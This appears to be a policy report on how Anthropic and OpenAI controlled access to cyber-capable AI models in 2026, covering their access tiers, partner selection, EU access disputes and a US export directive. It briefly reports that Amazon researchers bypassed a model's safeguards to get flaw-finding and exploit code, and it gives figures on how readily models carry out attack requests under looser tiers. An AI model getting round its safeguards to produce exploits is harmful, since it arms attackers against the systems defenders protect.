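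Some practitioners thought the alarm was excessive for a different reason. Isaac Evans, chief executive of the security company Semgrep, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model was a real technical advance, but that nobody yet knew how its test results would carry over to actual attacks.

### From a closed list to an application form

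On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had included too few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It also came closer to stating a rule for selection, which was that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

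That is a sensible way to rank targets, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it, because Anthropic didn't publish its estimates or explain the exceptions covered by "most". An organisation above the threshold also gained no right to join. Counting the people affected favours large companies and large countries. Most countries have fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so a national grid operator could supply every home in one of them and still fall short. Suppliers whose software runs in many countries reach the threshold much more easily, and many of the new members were suppliers. Anthropic didn't settle the list entirely alone, since it consulted the US government and the White House objected to a wider one.

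A week later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable passed requests on some topics, including much security work, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos, which had some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had called existing safeguards insufficient. The members' head start therefore ended after nine weeks for ordinary programming but lasted much longer for security work.

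| Date in 2026 | Days after launch | Who could newly use a Mythos model for security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | 0 | 11 launch partners and over 40 others |
| 2 June | 56 | About 150 more invited organisations |
| 21 August | 136 | Claude Enterprise customers, to scan their own code |
| 6 October | 182 | Organisations and individuals who pass verification |

In August, Anthropic offered the use of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner, Claude Security, that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, so a customer can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software.

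In October, Anthropic replaced most of the invitation system with access by verification. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and attest that they have protections such as multi-factor authentication. The lowest of three tiers, Defense Access, is open to individuals and covers work such as analysing malicious software. The middle tier is for teams that carry out authorised attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the highest tier, Specialized Access, which covers attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

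Glasswing members moved into the highest tier without a new review for current models. Others who want the same access must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Organisations that Anthropic invited in the spring therefore avoided a review that their competitors must pass in the autumn. The disadvantage to those competitors may be small, because Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most operators of critical infrastructure and aims to decide on applications for it within two days.

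Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current models on 9 November. They are again a single model with two sets of safeguards. They cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had planned to charge Glasswing partners in April. A refused applicant can use Fable, reapply after seven days or go to another developer. The later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes no appeal process, and Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

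### Were the launch partners Anthropic's allies?

Many of them had large investments in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at about 14 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion in June, and reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion more in April, the month of the launch. Microsoft had invested $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Amazon and Google would hold after Anthropic's planned stock market listing, generally without voting rights.

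The same companies supply Anthropic and sell Claude. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A May funding announcement from the investor GIC (2026) lists Broadcom, with Google, as a source of new chip capacity. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's IPO filing, reports that by October Broadcom was also helping to finance the chips through $42 billion of notes at 9 per cent interest.

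| Launch partner | Tie to Anthropic | Why its software matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Investor, main cloud supplier, sales channel, rival developer | Hosts other companies' systems |
| Google | Investor, chip supplier, sales channel, rival developer | Chrome, Android, cloud hosting |
| Microsoft | Investor, sales channel, rival in AI products | Windows, cloud hosting |
| Nvidia | Investor, chip maker | Software that runs AI chips |
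| Broadcom | Chip supplier, later also a financier | Server and network software |
| CrowdStrike | Rival in security tools | Runs on companies' computers with deep access |
| Palo Alto Networks | Rival in security tools | Firewalls |

Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation had no known ties to Anthropic nearly as large as those of the first five, though some may hold smaller stakes or buy Claude.

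Four of Project Glasswing's 11 partners are investors in Anthropic and a fifth is a major supplier, but this overlap alone is little evidence of favoritism. Very few companies can put billions of dollars into an AI developer, and most of those that can make software that runs everywhere. Anyone choosing partners purely by the damage an attack could do would still have picked Microsoft, Google and AWS, along with Apple and the Linux Foundation.

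Every launch partner that sells its own general-purpose AI models had invested in Anthropic. Two large developers without a known stake, OpenAI and Meta, were missing from the named list. OpenAI's absence is easy to explain, because it had strong models of its own and makes little of the software that other systems depend on, although Willison wished it had taken part. Meta's absence is harder to explain, because it runs WhatsApp and Facebook, and an attack on either could easily affect more than 100 million people. Meta may have been among the 40 unnamed organisations, so the list is a reason to suspect that investment influenced who got access, but doesn't prove it.

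Anthropic did give the model to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with its own security products. Being named as members also helped the two companies. Investors had marked down their shares a few weeks earlier for fear of Anthropic's model, and they could now present themselves as Anthropic's chosen partners. The unnamed members could not do this, nor could Zscaler and SentinelOne, whose shares had fallen for the same reason.

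The importance of the companies' software explains most of the launch list at least as well as their business ties to Anthropic do. But it doesn't explain the choice between companies of similar importance, where Anthropic could have preferred those it already knew and did business with. This could have happened without any intent to favour them, because a company that already hosts Claude is easier to brief in secret than one Anthropic doesn't know.

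### Did the expansion bring in those left out?

The named members on the April list included no telephone company, hospital group, or power or water utility, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. The June expansion filled much of this gap by sector. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had joined. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* adds Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weaker source that relies on industry reports, also lists Tenable, Netskope, BT and Hitachi. If those reports are right, three of the five security companies missing in April joined later.

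Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the new names, raise the earlier suspicion again. Both bought shares in Anthropic's May funding round, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and were reported as members days or weeks later. Their memory chips are in a huge number of phones and servers, and hardware was one of the sectors Anthropic wanted to add, so their importance again explains the choice about as well as their investment does. Micron, a third memory maker, invested in the same round but was not among the reported additions.

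Outsiders can't settle such cases because Anthropic published neither the full list nor its reasons. Even after the expansion, the first group had an eight-week head start, and European governments and banks kept complaining that they were shut out. However, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by 14 May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. An organisation that could get OpenAI's model instead had waited little more than a month since Glasswing's launch.

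### Large companies first, and flaws in everyone's software

Glasswing did protect incumbents first, as critics complain. Anthropic replies that the incumbents' customers benefit too, because a repair to Windows protects a hospital that runs Windows. This is a good answer for shared software, but not for code that a hospital or a water company wrote for itself. It also assumes that customers install patches promptly, and many don't. Those who don't may even be worse off for a while, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

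Security companies face a longer-lasting problem. They need Anthropic's best model to keep up with Anthropic's own scanner, but the verification programme requires separate approval for each service or product in which they use it for customers. The latest rules still don't let them offer a product in which customers give Mythos their own instructions. That restriction has a safety reason, since Claude Security doesn't allow it either, but it leaves Anthropic deciding what its competitors may sell. In June, The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported that customers and partners were growing fearful of Anthropic's power and its competing apps.

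Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a more unusual objection from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, added that this concentrates risk as well as power, because it gives thieves more reason to steal the model.

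Anthropic's own figures support Piper's argument. As of 22 May, it had yet to report 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws to the people who could fix them. The model had flagged more than 4,000 others as equally serious, but nobody had checked them. While a flaw remains unreported, Anthropic's staff could in principle exploit it, and so could anyone who broke into the company.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, defended the programme to Platformer as "really necessary". He expected freely downloadable models to match the best ones at finding bugs within about six months, after which any criminal gang could use them to find flaws. On that view, the only choice was who would find the existing flaws first. Anthropic also follows a published disclosure policy with a 90-day window. For many unpatched flaws, it posted a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details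 that doesn't reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them when it posted the hash.

A hash can show what Anthropic knew and when, but not that nobody used the flaw in the meantime. The public has to trust Anthropic's internal controls to prevent such use, and the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better place for the work.

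## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: admission by application

OpenAI had been taking applications from security workers for two months when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to look for suspicious ones. Neither safeguard could reliably distinguish defenders from attackers, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that such restrictions had hindered honest work. People who verified their identity would face fewer restrictions. Teams that wanted an even more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only programme.

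On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It would rely on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI didn't mention Anthropic, but its approach clearly differed from Anthropic's, which had given partners access by invitation.

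### How to apply, and what each tier unlocks

Individuals apply through ChatGPT's website. Under the current rules, they need a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key, a small device that confirms the account holder is the one signing in. Once these are in place, the identity company Persona checks the applicant's identity using a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

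Companies have a separate route. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that in April they had to go through an OpenAI representative. This was easier for large customers that already had one. Now any employee can start an application inside OpenAI's products, and an administrator submits it. OpenAI's form (*Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike* in the Albanian version) covers the organisation, its relationship with OpenAI and its plans for the model. The company must also agree to pay OpenAI's costs, without a cap, if somebody sues over misuse of the company's account. Governments apply separately and accept further limits on use.

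OpenAI then reviews the request, weighing identity, risk, intended use and what it calls the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. An ID check can confirm that an applicant is a real person, but someone has to judge the last criterion.

OpenAI has changed the tiers several times. In May, it grouped its security products under the name Daybreak, and in August it named the two tiers of approved access Blue and Red.

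| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks for security work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
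| Red with a further approval | Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what the models would do at each access level in May. When asked to write a program demonstrating a published security flaw, GPT-5.5 with ordinary access declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the program. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run the attack against a live website. OpenAI didn't expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the top tier mainly offered fewer restrictions.

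By August, Trusted Access for Cyber also offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI had trained to find zero-days and build exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent under Daybreak Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat Sol at finding new flaws and judging their severity, but did worse on another test that rewarded detailed vulnerability reports.

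Blue therefore helps with ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code or studying malicious software, but barely with simulated attacks. Independent penetration testers, whose job is to simulate attacks, can apply only for Blue. Among general models, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Monitoring and losing access

OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, automated systems look for suspicious activity by software that calls the models directly, and can cut off access when that activity passes an unpublished threshold. If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's activity can get the whole organisation suspended. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating the systems and that they will sometimes flag legitimate research. The suspension appears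 to last seven days. The appeals procedure is a single sentence that tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to misuse. Individuals lose it if their paid plan lapses or they remove their security key. OpenAI can end a company's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary, "in its sole discretion", for the security of its services or its business.

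### Who got the most permissive models first

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, a few hundred users according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. Other defenders who had passed the identity check could request it through a further form. Willison (2026) thought this extra application for the best tools didn't feel particularly different from Project Glasswing.

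Two days after the expansion, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined the programme. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and BlackRock. Five had also been launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The list included no hospitals, water companies or schools. OpenAI fairly described the members as already world-renowned for security, which is also a sign that reputation counted. Four smaller security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, were the first to receive usage credits from a $10 million fund.

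OpenAI's list also helped companies that Anthropic had left out. Zscaler wasn't among the named Glasswing partners but was on OpenAI's list nine days later. A company refused by one developer loses less when another developer has its own list, even if both prefer large companies.

OpenAI has released each later cyber model in much the same way, starting with selected users. It gave GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure, and GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of "trusted customer partners" before its August launch. One of these partners, the security company SpecterOps, which had also been on the April list, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI introduced the newest model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing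 alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

OpenAI has good reason to start with a few customers for a model that will attack a live target on request, because they are easier to supervise than thousands. It rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity under its safety framework, a level above the model's predecessor. But Anthropic made a similar argument for Glasswing. In April the two companies disagreed mainly about how dangerous their models at the time were, and OpenAI became more selective as its models became more capable.

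The choice of partners matters even more for companies that sell security services. Ordinary Daybreak customers may use the models only for internal work. To build them into a product or use them for clients, a security company must join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. It fills in a form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it thinks the company is a good fit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, the accounting firms EY, KPMG and PwC, and most of the best-known security vendors. A start-up that competes with CrowdStrike could pass every identity check and still be unable to offer its customers what CrowdStrike offers.

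### When a hospital and a security vendor want the same model

Whether such choices are unfair depends partly on what the developer is trying to achieve. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper, sets out a framework for "differential access", which means deliberately distributing AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. It offers developers three approaches:

- Promote access suits low-risk capabilities, such as those already found in freely downloadable models. The developer lets everyone in and may pay or help important defenders to start using the model.
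- Manage access suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks identities and sorts users into tiers, with more freedom for those it has better reason to trust.
- Deny by default is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as giving a criminal gang the abilities of a state. Only a few closely monitored defenders get the model, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

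To choose between them, a developer rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state), and uses the highest score. It then assesses applicants on maturity, which is how well an organisation can secure and use the model, and criticality, which is how much damage a break-in at the organisation would cause.

Suppose a small hospital with a two-person security team and a large security vendor both ask for a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself. If the model were no better than free alternatives, the developer would promote access, and both would get it. The hospital might also get help setting it up.

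If the model were as good as a human expert, the developer would manage access and treat the two applicants differently. The vendor scores high on both measures and would get the model with few safeguards, because each improvement it makes protects thousands of customers. The hospital scores low on maturity, since its two employees would struggle to investigate hundreds of reported flaws, and a thief who took over their account would have a powerful hacking tool.

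A small hospital's criticality is harder to judge. The hospital serves far fewer people than an operating system does, but an attack that shuts it down can endanger patients. The framework leaves the developer to decide whether to score it as critical. If the developer does, the hospital joins a group that the framework puts among the first priorities, to be reached with extra support or through the companies that protect it. Otherwise, it gets the ordinary model, like other small organisations.

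At the most dangerous level, the vendor might still get access, under strict security requirements. The hospital would not, but it could benefit if whoever controlled the model ran simulated attacks on the hospital's systems and reported the weaknesses.

*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's April action plan, gave priority to organisations that protect thousands or millions of others, and to the financial sector. OpenAI judged that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't operate the models themselves, and intended to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. Under the partner programme, the vendor keeps the model and sends the hospital its findings. A hospital can also apply for Blue, which should be enough for reviewing code and investigating incidents, and hire a partner for simulated attacks.

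This is probably the right arrangement for the hospital's security, provided it can afford the vendor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports a commitment that may help with the cost. But the arrangement fits badly with the principle OpenAI announced, because an organisation that only wants to defend itself does poorly under a rule that rewards defending others. The hospital also depends on a vendor that OpenAI selected, and the vendor gets a service to sell.

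The framework has its own weakness as a safeguard against favouritism. Its criteria for selecting defenders include reputation and peer references, and it suggests that a developer consider preferential early access for defenders it has a strong relationship with. This is practical when moving quickly, but it would also justify giving early access to the developer's existing business partners. The paper does warn that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and even lead to lawsuits.

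Under managed access, independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose dangerous capabilities as models improve, because they are numerous and hard to supervise. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals, but its current rules don't let individuals apply for Red.

### How much discretion remains

For Blue, verification removes much of OpenAI's discretion. An individual can read most of the requirements in advance and meet them without knowing anyone at the company. Criticising OpenAI in public should not make the ID check any harder for a researcher to pass. Anthropic offered individuals nothing comparable until October.

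OpenAI still sets the checks, though, and some honest people can't pass them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so a defender in an unsupported country can't qualify. Others have trouble with the identity check. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Alenezi describes himself as a certified bug hunter, someone companies pay to report flaws, and says his identity check kept failing and restarting. In another forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user who had already been verified lost access in July when a paid plan lapsed, and then couldn't pass the identity check again. OpenAI's email had told the user to contact support about errors, but support replied that it couldn't override the result.

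Automated verification avoids personal favouritism, but OpenAI's support staff can neither reverse a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant has nobody to argue with. The company has also removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical fault in its process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but under the current requirements and with no guarantee of readmission.

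Two forum posts are too few to show how common these problems are. OpenAI's announcements mention "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams but don't give the number of applications, refusals or appeals, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from them. They also don't show whether large companies wait less time than small ones, or how outcomes differ by applicants' country.

Verification has reduced OpenAI's discretion much less for Red and GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation that passes the identity check only becomes eligible for consideration. OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs, but no score that guarantees admission. A company it turns down can still use Blue, hire one of the chosen partners, or apply to Anthropic.

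## Foreign governments and banks left without Mythos

Every launch partner Anthropic named in April 2026 was American, although European governments and banks use the same operating systems and browsers that Mythos Preview was finding flaws in. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls foreign diplomats complaining that Project Glasswing had started with only US participants.

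The UK was better placed, because AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment within a week of the announcement. Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about the model, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked from the talks, but it hadn't been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wouldn't say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

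AISI had advantages that the EU's AI Office lacked. It had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before release. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in late 2025 it was struggling to fill senior posts because its pay was rigid and hiring took months. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers while keeping leaks and bureaucracy to a minimum (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). That is a fair reason to prefer AISI as a tester, but it doesn't explain why European banks were left out, since JPMorganChase got the model to defend itself, not to evaluate it.

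### What the banks said they lacked

In late April, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, urged the EU in public to insist on getting Mythos. It argued that a European bank without the model had no realistic way to test its systems against an attacker who had it. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, as well as JPMorganChase, were already evaluating the model. The European Central Bank held calls with the chief risk officers of euro-area lenders and began collecting information on how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks. On 4 May the euro area's finance ministers discussed the problem in Brussels without finding a solution.

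European banks benefited indirectly from Glasswing whenever a partner repaired software they also used. But nobody outside a bank would scan the code it had written for itself. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that banks were among the most alarmed because they still relied on ageing software and were so closely connected that one failure could set off others.

Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was calmer. He told the European Parliament on 6 May that companies were already successfully patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in exploiting flaws but perhaps not in finding them. But de Vries's point only partly answers the Bundesbank, because a bank that wants to rehearse an attack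 needs a model that is good at attacking.

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned in April that giving banks broad access immediately would be a systemic risk. The results could overwhelm incident-response teams at a bank without the staff and systems to deal with them. Glasswing's results lend this some support, because the model found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could patch them. A bank that fell behind in the same way would also hold a long list of its own unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

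But the flaws exist whether or not a bank knows about them, and Anthropic expected other companies to catch up with Mythos within a year. FINMA's warning is therefore a good reason to start with a few well-staffed banks and add others gradually, but not to exclude every euro-area bank at the start.

### OpenAI's offer to Brussels

Anthropic missed the Parliament's hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Within days, OpenAI offered the European Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British chancellor who headed the company's work with governments. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Its EU Cyber Action Plan promised access for the AI Office, governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers.

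Osborne presented the offer as a matter of principle, saying that "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". It also won OpenAI goodwill in Brussels. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the company's engagement at a press briefing where he also acknowledged that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access. That goodwill was useful to OpenAI because the AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over it in August. There is no evidence that the Commission promised anything in return, but a regulator that receives a scarce model as a favour risks losing access if it annoys the company that supplied it.

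Anthropic's talks with the EU moved more slowly. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for Mythos. In early June, Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos 5, which it was about to release. The Financial Times' report that ENISA had joined Glasswing was premature, because the agency got the model only three months later.

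On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the EU could not yet use. The EU had waited about five months longer than AISI and still didn't have Anthropic's best model. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's offer had led to lasting access.

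ENISA's access didn't extend to banks. Banks that Anthropic hadn't invited in June had to wait for its code scanner in August or its application scheme in October.

### What EU law let Brussels demand

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but Anthropic hadn't put Mythos Preview on general sale anywhere. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, told Politico that this was why the EU had been sidelined.

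Under a partial exception in EU guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally is still treated as being on the market if the company couldn't offer some product or service in the EU without it, or if its use affects the rights of people there. Suppose Anthropic used Mythos Preview to check the code of a chatbot it sold in Germany. The Commission could argue that the check was essential to the service, and Anthropic could reply that it had sold chatbots for years without Mythos. In April the Commission was still examining what EU law implied for the model.

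The AI Office also could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Before then, Brussels had to rely mainly on a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic had signed. Regnier said in May that once the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

Even then, the powers would not have given the Bundesbank what it wanted. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either to check the provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It doesn't give banks the right to use the model on their own systems. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of connected products to build them securely from December 2027, but it doesn't oblige anyone to share a security tool.

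The Commission's legal position improved over the summer. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale worldwide, and since Mythos 5 is the same model underneath, it became harder to argue that Mythos wasn't on the EU market. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. The prospect of enforcement may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement". According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first real test of the rules came in October, over incidents at AI labs.

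### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter barring any foreign national from using either model without a licence. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

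The concern came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of Glasswing's launch partners. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and said other models on sale could find them too.

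Anthropic later gave evidence that others could check. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published nothing comparable to support its own account. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on this bypass. It is less useful for judging whether someone might find a worse one, which Anthropic itself thought likely.

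#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one:

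- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground, a rule about military intelligence in listed countries, is narrower than Commerce's directive. The rule could justify blocking a user in Moscow, but the directive also blocked a nurse in Toronto and a French engineer at Anthropic's office.

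Using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic employee who handles the weights plausibly receives the technology, but an ordinary user only gets answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call that a release. Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

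The government could argue that access gradually transfers the technology, because a foreign developer can train its own model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as an export of this kind, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this arguable and the overall legal framework plausible on its face. However, this argument would justify controlling dangerous answers, and a ban on every foreign user would need proof that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

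No court settled these questions while the directive was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### A ban on foreigners becomes a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, but kept its older models available. The shutdown took Mythos 5 from the security teams it was meant for. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that about 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using Mythos Preview before the ban, and that many were just getting started. More than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s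 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

The British government spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt its citizens and companies. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", because the aim was to make the models safe for users everywhere. That reasoning would make sense for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, if the safeguards had been broken. It makes less sense for Mythos 5, which went only to selected defenders and was designed with fewer safeguards.

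The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, that Monday. Over dinner, representatives of several members suggested to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that allied countries or companies might get access as trusted partners. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that they reached no agreement. On Wednesday, President Macron raised the idea again with the other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

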